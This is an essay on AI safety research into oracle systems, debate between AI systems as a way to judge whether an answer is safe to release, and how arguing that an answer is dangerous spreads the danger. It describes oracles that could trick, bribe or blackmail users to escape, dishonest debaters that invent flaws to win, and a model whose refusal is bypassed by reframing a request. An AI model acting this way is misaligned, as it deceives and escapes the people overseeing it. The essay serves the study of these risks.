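# How debating the danger of an AI oracle's answer exposes judges and transcripts to that danger

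## Oracles, debate and information hazards

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Some answers may be too dangerous to pass on. One proposal for deciding which is to have two AI systems debate before a judge, one arguing that the answer is safe to release and the other that it is too dangerous. The system arguing for danger has to explain how someone could misuse the answer, so the debate can spread the knowledge it is meant to contain. Very few people have written about this problem directly. The nearest evidence comes from the theory of debate, the way courts handle secrets, cryptography and measurements of how AI models reason.

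### What an oracle can do by answering

Researchers have studied AI oracles as a safety measure. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a system far more intelligent than people could steer the future by flawed goals. A system that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do this. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an oracle perfectly confined except for its answers, and pointed out that it could still escape through them. An oracle with goals of its own might trick, bribe or blackmail its users into setting it free.

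Two designs are meant to make an oracle's answers safer to read. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in rare, randomly chosen cases where nobody reads its answer and an automatic system scores it instead, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. The low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, which may be just "yes" and "no".

Both designs deal with the oracle's motives, but an oracle with no motives can still do harm. Bengio and colleagues (2025) observed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an oracle's users act on what they read. A forecast can therefore change the outcome it predicts. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a fictional company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after investors and customers read a forecast of 6. A correct answer can also help somebody who wants to hurt others, and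 a hearing about whether to release the answer has to weigh that danger. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that Anthropic had used its Claude model that summer to discover cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in computing charges. The people who must repair a weak cipher need such a result, but it is also useful to anyone who wants to break the cipher.

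*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an oracle could word its advice so that it helps only the well-meaning. It models a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where whatever one gains the other loses, and both can read the oracle's advice. Working out the attacker's best strategy from scratch is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But in almost all such games, an attacker who already has the defender's best strategy can find his own by solving a system of linear equations, which computer scientists believe is easier. So if public advice always lets the defender play perfectly, the attacker can use it to play perfectly too.

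The theorem applies only to perfect help in a strict conflict, where the attacker is at least as able as the defender and the oracle cannot tell them apart. In a second model, where the players lack information rather than computing power, the oracle can do better by withholding some of what it knows. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states, in which knowing the state helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two. If the oracle always reveals the state, the gains cancel and the defender's expected payoff is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it reveals the state only when that favours the defender, the expected payoff rises to 3/4. This is a reason to let a review end in partial release as well as full release or refusal.

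### Why reviewers may miss the danger

Someone has to read the answer and judge what other people could do with it, and with a strong system that reader may not understand the answer well enough to judge. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended.

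Computers can do part of the checking. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. People must still confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had asked, and at that date nobody had done so. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that the scarce resource is human attention. DeMillo and Lipton regard the whole release as a kind of pollution, but their point about attention is hard to dispute.

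Reviewers can also check whether an answer is correct more easily than they can judge how it might be used. A verified proof shows that a theorem is true, but not what anyone could do with it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who came to understand the new ideas would find uses for them, some of them practical. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques, borrowed from ergodic theory, in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. If a specialist can be so surprised by where his own method applies, a reviewer new to the method is very unlikely to be able to list its uses.

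Nobody has suggested that these manuscripts are dangerous, but they show how hard a text can be to read, and a dangerous answer from an oracle could be just as hard. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) gives the example of a plan for a bridge with a catastrophic flaw that is hard to detect. An engineer could read every page of the plan and approve it without noticing the flaw. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) includes a worse variant among the risks of oracles, in which answers that are hard to verify serve a plan the user knows nothing about.

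### The debate procedure

The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts suggests a way forward. It was hard to find among 722 papers, but once somebody points to the line, a reader has only that line to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a procedure on this difference. In its simplest form it has five parts:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
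2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, for instance by asking which debater told the most useful truth.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a fact that the judge can assess, and a debater who abandons that line, for example by proposing Hawaii instead, loses. In OpenAI's *AI safety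 via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, Amodei and Irving compare debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a critic needs to find only one point where a false answer fails. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice announces how many primes there are below a trillion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about forty rounds only one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

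The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone in polynomial time can solve the problems in P. If one system can give the judge evidence to check, the judge can also solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters and a debate of polynomial length, the judge can solve the problems in PSPACE, which are all those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

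Irving and colleagues rightly call this an analogy, because real debaters are imperfect and people are not algorithms. They ask readers to imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, but the judge does not know what most of the words in the lemma mean. The debaters would have to narrow the dispute to one inference so simple that a layperson could check its logic without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues admit that this example will leave readers uneasy. People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot expose.

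The experiment in "AI safety via debate" is small but encouraging. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and each had named its digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. It won 74.4% when the dishonest debater could change its answer during the game, so it helps to have debaters commit to their claims before they start.

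### Debating whether to release an answer

In a debate over whether an oracle's answer is safe to release, one debater argues that it is and the other argues that it is too dangerous. The judge, which may be a person, a panel or another AI model, decides whether to release the answer, withhold it or release part of it.

This stretches the original proposal in two ways. First, Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training, so that a system that had learned to win by honesty could afterwards answer questions without a debate. A hearing on each doubtful answer uses the same procedure after training as well. Second, they let both debaters choose their positions, even the same one, so that nobody had to defend a falsehood. A hearing on release assigns the sides, which fixes the claims at least in outline but may require one debater to persuade the judge of something untrue.

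In another respect the question suits debate well. To call an answer safe is to say that, among all the things people might do with it, none is seriously harmful. To call it dangerous is to say that at least one is. In the notation of Irving and colleagues, with *q* for the question and *H* for the judge, the case against release succeeds in a two-statement debate if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

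This means that some misuse *x* convinces the judge whatever rebuttal *y* the other side offers. The debater against release needs only one such *x*, much as Bob needed only one false range. But *x* describes how to do harm, and here the judge has to hear it.

Irving and colleagues discussed dangerous answers only briefly. They wrote that if an answer is too long to show in full, a debater can safely warn of its bad consequences while most of the text stays hidden. But the warning may itself reveal dangerous information, depending on how detailed it is. They also noted that debate in general copes badly with conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Judgements about danger often rest on such evidence, and a debate that focuses on one decisive fact may skip over how likely anyone is to attempt the misuse and how likely they are to succeed.

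### Data, ideas and attention

How much a warning reveals depends on what kind of knowledge makes the answer dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition excludes falsehoods, though they can also do harm. He sorted the hazards by the form in which the information travels, and three of his six forms matter most for debate.

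A data hazard lies in specific details. Bostrom's example is the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. A reader who knows that such weapons exist but lacks the drawings and figures is still far from having one.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction. That idea may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, since "the details can be figured out". Sometimes people need even less, because merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed.

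An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has an enormous number of possibilities to search, and anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens the search. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

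Burglary illustrates the three kinds of hazard. The code for a particular alarm is data. The thought that a whole make of alarm might fail when the power goes out is an idea, from which a competent burglar can work out the rest. A neighbourhood newsletter that lists the houses with flimsy back doors draws attention to what any passer-by could see, which saves the burglar a week of searching.

The danger in this example depends on the burglar's skill. A sentence that means nothing to a lay judge may give a trained reader of the full debate transcript the only information they were missing, so the judge's confusion is poor evidence that the sentence is harmless.

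The type of hazard determines which precautions can work. With a data hazard, a debater can black out the code and still tell the judge that it opens the door. Hiding details does not protect against an idea hazard, because a capable adversary can work them out alone. Even Armstrong and O'Rourke's most restricted oracle, which may answer only "yes" or "no", offers no protection here. If a physicist had asked it in 1938 whether a fission bomb was possible, a "yes" would have been dangerous.

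## Why arguing that an answer is dangerous spreads the danger

A debate over that physicist's question would have given away much more than a "yes". To persuade a judge that the answer was too dangerous to release, a debater would have had to explain why a bomb was feasible and roughly what stood in the way of building one. Any hearing on a dangerous answer runs into this difficulty, for reasons that take only three steps to set out:

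1. Anyone can say that an answer is dangerous, so a sensible judge demands specifics.
2. The specifics that convince a judge are often the specifics that would help someone misuse the answer.
3. Judges remember what they hear, and transcripts preserve it.

A debate can spread dangerous knowledge even when the judge reaches the right verdict and withholds the answer. Exposure is the dangerous knowledge that the debate adds to what people, records or models already hold. Nobody seems to have measured exposure in such a debate, so support for each step of the argument has to come from reasoning and from neighbouring fields.

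### An answer about locks

Suppose that a company that makes door locks asks an oracle how to reduce the number of faulty cylinders leaving its factory. The oracle replies with forty pages on metalwork. A table on page 31 shows that one machine has left the same tiny irregularity in every cylinder for twenty years. The company can adjust the machine in an afternoon. But the irregularity also means that one cheap tool would open several million locks already on people's doors, which the oracle never mentions. (The flaw and the tool are fictional.)

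A burglar who stole the forty pages would probably give up by page three. But the debater arguing against release tells the judge that the table on page 31 amounts to a master key. Anyone who hears this no longer needs to understand metalwork or read the other thirty-nine pages. They also learn what the table can be used for, which may never have occurred to them.

The debater for release then objects that the tool would jam. If the objection stands, the answer looks safe, so the debater against release explains how to keep the tool from jamming. The two debaters have now improved the burglar's tool by arguing their sides well.

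A debater who points to the dangerous part of an oracle's answer also shows it to anyone who wants to misuse it. Software repairs create a similar problem. When a company repairs a flaw in a program, attackers compare the new version with the old one, and the difference often leads them to the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that working back from a repair to a usable attack once took days or weeks and now takes hours.

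A case from biology shows how much an argument can add to a technical result. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2019) describes Australian researchers who were looking for a way to control mouse populations and in 2001 published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people worried that a similar change might let smallpox escape its vaccine. To argue against publishing the paper, a critic had to draw that connection for people who might never have made it.

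### Five levels of disclosure

The debater against release can choose how much to say. In the lock case the choices run roughly as follows.

| Level | What the debater discloses | The lock example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That there is a danger | "This answer is too dangerous to release." |
| 2 | The kind of harm | It would help burglars. |
| 3 | What is affected, and at what cost | Anyone with a cheap tool could open several million installed locks of one make. |
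| 4 | An outline of the method | The tool exploits an irregularity that one machine leaves in every cylinder. |
| 5 | Working steps | The dimensions of the tool and how to use it. |

If a debater only asserts that an answer about locks is dangerous, nobody should be convinced, because the debater wants to win. Adding that the answer could help a burglar tells the judge little more, since almost anything about locks might. If the debater says how many locks are at risk and what the tool costs, the judge has something to weigh but must take both figures on trust. An outline of the method lets an engineer check whether the claim is plausible, and working steps let the judge try the tool on a door.

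A good locksmith could work from the outline, without the working steps an ordinary burglar needs. The speed-up that Landolt and colleagues describe suggests that an amateur with a strong AI model may soon be able to do the same.

Sometimes knowing only the kind of harm is enough to interest people in pursuing it. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and began developing its own. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. Japan and al-Qaeda still had to do the work themselves.

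Level 3 therefore looks like the most promising place to stop. It covers what the judge most needs to know, which is how much damage is possible and how little it would take to cause, and it still leaves the burglar with a search to do. But a dishonest debater can make up figures as easily as an honest one can report them.

### Testing the argument

*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), an essay on secrecy among AI safety researchers, explains why bare claims of danger deserve little trust. People gain status by saying that their ideas are too dangerous to share, and nobody can prove them wrong without seeing the ideas. The essayist often learned one of these secrets later and recognised it as an idea that had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results.

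A debater in a release hearing has an even stronger motive to exaggerate, since it wins if the judge believes it. Miller, Yampolskiy, Häggström and Armstrong analysed a similar problem in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. A player receives advice from an oracle that may be friendly or hostile, and a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can. The friendly oracle can therefore earn trust only by doing something a hostile one could not or would not do. In one of their games, it points to the door with the great prize behind it, which a hostile oracle would never do.

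The obvious way for a debater to prove that an answer is dangerous is to give a method that works, which a bluffing debater cannot do. But a working method is level 5, so the most reliable proof of the debater's honesty is also the information most useful to a burglar.

One response is to penalise false alarms. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has exposed it. That helps only if someone can find out that the alarm was false, which usually requires looking at the specifics of the alleged danger.

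Lewis and colleagues give an example in which everyone acted in good faith. In 2013 researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and a journal agreed to publish their papers without the genetic sequence. This secrecy limited how many groups could work on the problem. A correction appeared in 2016, only after other laboratories had obtained the bacteria and their tests had contradicted the original claim.

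Researchers design debates to bring out specifics. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will win by "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints" rather than by salesmanship. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) instructs AI debaters to support their claims with quotations, up to 250 words. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that a debate can end once one side says something specific enough for the judge to check. In the lock debate, the judge can check very little until a debater outlines the method.

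An example from Mattsson and colleagues shows how hard it is to explain a danger without teaching it. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said instead that a coworker might try to make them unhappy and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics with sample phrases. A judge who asks how someone could misuse an answer is making a request like the second one.

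Keeping quiet about a danger causes problems for people who advise governments on pandemics. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines a proposal to stockpile high-end respirators. Enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, even at a low price of $500 each, and they would last only about five years. To justify this expense, advocates need to explain in detail which new pathogens could defeat ordinary equipment, which they are reluctant to do. The post quotes an adviser who says such advocacy makes outsiders suspicious and has already caused a backlash.

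Still, some evidence can convince a judge without helping a burglar. The number of installed locks and the cost of replacing them matter a great deal to the judge but are almost useless to the burglar. The judge might also watch an assistant open a lock while a screen hides the method. Cryptographers have made that idea precise with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

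Rhetorical tricks are a less welcome way to convince a judge without informing them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used extra jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a framing that fixed on an early piece of evidence. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The sample was too small to confirm an effect for any one trick, and the researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI model. But either side could use the tricks, including the side accusing an innocent suspect. A judge who is satisfied with less detail may therefore be responding to style.

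So the second step of the argument is often true but not always, and a safer hearing would have to exploit the exceptions.

Arguing that an answer is dangerous can leave the dangerous part in people's memories and in written records. A person who has heard how to open the locks cannot decide to forget it. If the judge is an AI model, its written reasoning may contain the dangerous part even when its verdict does not. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked how to get mace past airport security. The model refused in its final answer, but its reasoning described ways of hiding the mace. Similarly, an AI judge might write out the lock attack while reasoning about why nobody should see it.

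Removing the dangerous content from a transcript afterwards would be difficult. Wu and colleagues tested 18 models that screen text for unsafe content, and most classified reasoning less accurately than prompts or final answers. The models were far worse at identifying which words made a text unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the annotators' evidence, the best model scored below 15 on reasoning. A clerk who relied on such a model to redact a transcript would probably miss much of the dangerous content.

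But a dangerous record does no harm while it stays locked away. The third step therefore establishes only a risk of harm, whose size depends on who attends the hearing and what happens to the transcript.

### What researchers have written about the problem

Miller and his co-authors described a related problem in 2020, when they proposed training hostile oracles as practice for dealing with untrustworthy AI. In chess, a hostile oracle looks for moves that seem good but lose the game. They pointed out that the same training in other fields could create information hazards. For instance, if a player were designing beneficial microbes in a simulation, the hostile oracle would do best by persuading the player to design a deadly virus that looked beneficial, so training it would amount to searching for disguised bioweapons.

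They compared this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, and suggested that it might be necessary to erase the oracle's strategies before any human could see them. They added that knowing how to build a hostile oracle might itself be hazardous. Their warning also applies to hearings on whether to release an answer, though they did not have these in mind. A debater arguing against release does better the more harmful the uses it can find for an answer, so training one means training a system to look for misuses.

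Kovařík and Carey briefly raised the problem a year earlier. In their mathematical model of debate, the judge performs a single experiment after the arguments, and the debaters' scores depend on both the arguments and the experiment. An experiment normally only supplies information, but in a remark on possible extensions, they allowed for dangerous experiments, which sometimes bypass the debate and directly set both debaters' scores and the size of the error. In the lock case, building the tool to see whether it works might be such an experiment.

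Kovařík and Carey's extension treats the danger as arising when the judge checks, but exposure can happen earlier, as soon as a debater speaks. A natural way to include this, which they don't discuss, is to give every transcript a penalty based on how much it would help someone misuse it.

Neither debater would be penalized for the harm to people with vulnerable locks, because that harm isn't counted in their scores, which still add up to zero. The debater against release is supposed to argue for caution, but it does best by disclosing whatever it takes to win.

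The organisers could deduct points from a debater for every dangerous detail it reveals. But somebody would have to decide which details are dangerous, and the scores would no longer add up to zero. Kovařík and Carey warn that when rewards are not zero-sum, debaters may benefit from cooperating at the expense of accuracy. To avoid losing points, both debaters might keep their arguments too vague to help the judge.

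### When a hearing is worth the risk

Whether to hold a hearing depends on six quantities:

- *h*, the chance that the answer is dangerous;
- *B*, the gain from releasing a safe answer;
- *H*, the harm from releasing a dangerous answer;
- *a*, the judge's accuracy, meaning the chance of a correct verdict;
- *q*, the chance that the hearing leaks;
- *K*, the harm if the argument about a dangerous answer leaks.

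The expected value of a hearing is then

(1 − *h*)*aB* − *h*(1 − *a*)*H* − *hqK*.

The gain (1 − *h*)*aB* comes from safe answers that the judge correctly releases. The loss *h*(1 − *a*)*H* comes from dangerous answers that the judge releases by mistake. The loss *hqK* comes from leaks, which can happen whatever the verdict. Withholding the answer without a hearing brings neither gain nor harm, so its value is zero. A hearing is better than withholding if

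*q* < [(1 − *h*)*aB* − *h*(1 − *a*)*H*] / *hK*.

For illustration, we can use *B* = 10, *H* = 200, *a* = 0.9 and *K* = 400. *K* is larger than *H* because the leaked argument comes with an explanation of how to use the answer, while a burglar who gets only the answer still has to understand page 31.

If the chance *h* that the answer is dangerous is 10%, correct releases add 8.1 and mistaken ones subtract 2, for a net gain of 6.1. Leaks subtract 40*q*, where *q* is the chance of a leak, so the hearing is worth holding if *q* is below about 15%. When *h* is 20%, the limit on *q* is 4%. When *h* is 30%, correct releases add 6.3 and mistaken ones subtract 6, so the limit falls to 0.25%, or one leak in 400 hearings. If *h* is above about 31%, holding a hearing is worse than withholding the answer, even if the hearing never leaks.

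The limit on *q* falls as *h* rises, whatever the other numbers are, so hearings unfortunately become harder to justify as answers become more worrying. With a more suspicious answer, there is less to gain from release and more to lose from a mistake, and the hearing is more likely to have something dangerous to leak.

The third option is to release the answer without a hearing, which is worth (1 − *h*)*B* − *hH*. With the same numbers, this is better than withholding only when *h* is below about 5%. If the chance of a leak is 5%, a hearing is better than both when *h* is between about 0.6% and 18%. A hearing is therefore best for answers that are probably safe but too doubtful to release unexamined.

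An accuracy of 0.9 is a generous assumption. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of groups using weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. With the illustrative numbers and *h* = 0.1, a judge needs an accuracy of about 69% for a hearing to beat withholding, so neither result would be enough.

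This was a hard test for people, though, because the judges were not experts and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. AI judges scored higher but did not always benefit from the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. At *h* = 0.1, an accuracy of 78.9% would lower the acceptable chance of a leak from 15% to about 7%.

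The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on safe and dangerous answers, but a good judge doesn't have to be. Suppose a cautious judge withholds 98% of dangerous answers but releases only 80% of safe ones. At *h* = 0.3, the acceptable chance of a leak then rises from 0.25% to almost 4%. Since a mistaken release does twenty times as much harm as a safe release does good, a judge should accept quite a few false alarms to avoid one mistaken release.

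### Why not withhold every doubtful answer?

Withholding every answer that raises serious doubts would be much simpler. Nobody would have to explain the danger, so no explanation could leak, and nobody would need to vet judges or guard transcripts. The calculation supports withholding very suspicious answers. Lewis and colleagues also advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

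Blocking doubtful answers without a hearing is less attractive as a general policy, because someone still has to decide which answers are doubtful. If a bare claim of danger is enough, anybody can block any answer, and the company may never learn why its locks are faulty. If more is required, someone has to hear the case for danger, which amounts to a smaller hearing. Lewis and colleagues add that information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable because uncertainty calls for caution, and a good hearing produces such information.

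Withholding the answer can also leave people in danger. The formula gives withholding a value of zero, which is right only if nobody else discovers the flaw. If burglars find it by themselves, millions of households will have weak locks and no warning. Landolt and colleagues argue that independent discovery is becoming more likely for software, because AI agents can find the same flaw cheaply. The case for refusing to look into the answer is weaker when secrecy would delay discovery only briefly.

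A middle course is to give the answer first to those who can repair the damage. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. In their game-theoretic model, giving a new AI model to defenders first does more good than giving it to everyone at once or to nobody.

The oracle could likewise give its answer to the lock company alone. But the traditional practice of telling the manufacturer first works only if attackers do not already know of the flaw, the manufacturer can repair it before they find it, and users install the repair before attackers learn from it. Browser makers can send an update over the internet, but the lock company would have to replace several million cylinders by hand, and burglars would learn from its first recall notice which make to study. Whoever decides to share the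 answer only with the company must also understand the danger first.

### Debaters who invent dangers

So far the debater against release has had a real danger to describe. When the answer is safe, that debater can win only by exaggerating or inventing a danger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a prompt for a deliberately dishonest debater. If the solution is correct, this debater must convince the judge that it contains a fatal flaw, and may invent a plausible-sounding error to do so. A debater in a release hearing would not need to be told to lie if lying were the easiest way to win.

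Two patterns that Kovařík and Carey found in their model help such a debater. One arises when a claim is true only if every condition on a list holds, as with the claim that an answer is safe. The honest debater has to establish every condition, while the opponent can fill the time with other matters. If there are more conditions than the honest debater has turns, the judge may end up completely wrong.

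In the other pattern, the dishonest debater stalls by raising an unlikely problem, and the honest debater has to spend a turn on an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. In the lock debate, the debater against release might say that the tool would also open hotel safes. The debater for release would have to explain why it wouldn't, perhaps because the safes contain a part that blocks it. A thief who reads the transcript would learn from this truthful explanation which part to defeat.

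The judge's natural defence against invented dangers is to demand detail, since false claims tend to fail under questioning. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* would require anyone claiming that an AI research idea is too dangerous to share to provide, among other things, strong evidence that the idea works on real systems at scale and that the field does not already know it. Applied to locks, that would mean building the tool and trying it on real doors. The judge would rarely believe in an invented danger, but whenever the danger was real, the hearing would have produced a working burglar's tool.

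Hearing only one side would avoid the exchange of objections and repairs, but it would probably make the verdict worse, because without an opponent nobody has a reason to point out that a claimed danger is imaginary. Carro and colleagues also tested judges who questioned a single AI expert arguing for one answer, and the judges' accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The formula also leaves out leaks from hearings on safe answers. A debater trying to invent a danger in a safe answer may find a real weakness unrelated to it, such as a different fault in the same locks. Suppose a leak from a hearing on a safe answer does a tenth as much harm as a leak from a hearing on a dangerous one, a harm of 40 instead of 400. At *h* = 0.1, nine hearings in ten concern safe answers, so counting these leaks lowers the acceptable chance of a leak from about 15% to 8%.

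## Partial disclosure: how much a judge needs to see

A hearing can leak less of a dangerous answer if the judge sees less of it. Under partial disclosure, the judge hears only part of the case that the answer is dangerous, in the hope that this is enough for a sound verdict. The theory of debate gives some support to this hope, because even an ordinary debate settles a question without showing the judge most of the relevant arguments.

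### One debate out of a million

Two debaters who speak three times each, with ten possible replies at every turn, could have a million different debates, and the judge hears only one. Irving and colleagues picture these debates as a tree that branches at every turn. The full reason an answer is right may be spread over the whole tree, but they argue that a single path is good evidence about the rest if two strong opponents chose it.

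The opponents' choices make the path informative. If Alice is right, she has a good reply to anything Bob might say. Bob has three turns with ten options each, so she must be ready for 1,000 different debates, but she doesn't have to recite them. Bob searches for one that she would lose. If he finds none, he loses whichever he picks, and the judge can infer from his loss that the other 999 would have gone no better for him. Similarly, an amateur who couldn't explain a single move in a game between two Go professionals can still tell who won by counting the score at the end.

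The tree also explains the link to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Such a computer can search the tree by following one path to the end, noting who won, erasing the path and trying the next. This takes a million passes, but the computer never stores more than six statements and a few notes. In a debate, the debaters do this searching, and the judge needs only enough time to check one path. The theorem assumes that the debaters search perfectly. If Bob overlooks the one path on which Alice loses, the judge won't see it.

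A judge may not need to remember the whole path. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this "windowed" judge is as powerful as one who remembers everything, provided no single statement is too long. The debate about counting primes shows why. At each step the judge needs only the disputed count for a range, Alice's count for half of that range, and Bob's choice of which half to dispute next.

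Other theorists have made the judge even weaker. In *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012), the checker's memory grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. Without randomness, such a checker can handle only problems in P, but with coin tosses it can check debates on every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of simple logic gates can apply the judge's decision rule, the number of bits is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, or roughly three letters of text.

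These results are about algorithms, and Irving and colleagues warn that people may judge worse when they can see only a window of the debate. In Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories, judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with the debater who used rhetorical tricks in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for the other judges. Eight judgements are very few, but they suggest that looking for inconsistencies helps judges resist such tricks. A window would take away this defence, because a judge who sees statement 90 but not statement 5 cannot notice that they contradict each other.

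### What a few pixels can settle

The digit experiment in "AI safety via debate" (2018) tested partial disclosure on a small scale. The honest debater and the liar both saw the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but they could pick misleading ones.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins if the liar can change its digit | Honest side's wins if both name their digits first |
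|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% somewhat overstates how much debate helped. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits, so guessing would have scored 10%. Once both debaters had named a digit, the judge only had to choose between those two. The middle column is a fairer comparison because the judge again chose among all ten digits, and any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. Debate still helped, by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

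When the judge saw four pixels instead of six, the honest debater did 14.7 points worse if the liar could change its story, but only 3.7 points worse if both debaters had named their digits first. So committing to claims in advance matters more when the judge sees less.

The liar also found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. Under that rule, an honest debater could not disprove a false 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke. The same problem could arise in a hearing that keeps certain details from the judge. If debaters may not mention the dimensions of the burglar's tool, the honest one cannot show that it is too wide for the keyhole.

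Human judges can also often answer correctly after seeing a small part of the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters, many of them from a university debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. They revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and judges were right 84% of the time. When a single adviser argued for one answer, the adviser revealed 5.8% and judges were right 74% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a judge has no reason to trust a lone adviser, who must therefore keep quoting, while in a debate a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes anything. When GPT-4 took the human debaters' place in 2023, debate no longer improved accuracy, which was 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser.

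The judges in that study lost a small fraction of a point from their score for each extra round they requested, because an unlimited debate could have revealed the entire story. A release hearing could likewise deduct points when its judge asks for more details. The deduction should probably be small, since in 33% of the study's mistaken verdicts the judge had stopped too early.

But neither experiment involved anything dangerous. No pixel is more harmful to reveal than another, whereas one table on page 31 could help a burglar more than the other thirty-nine pages.

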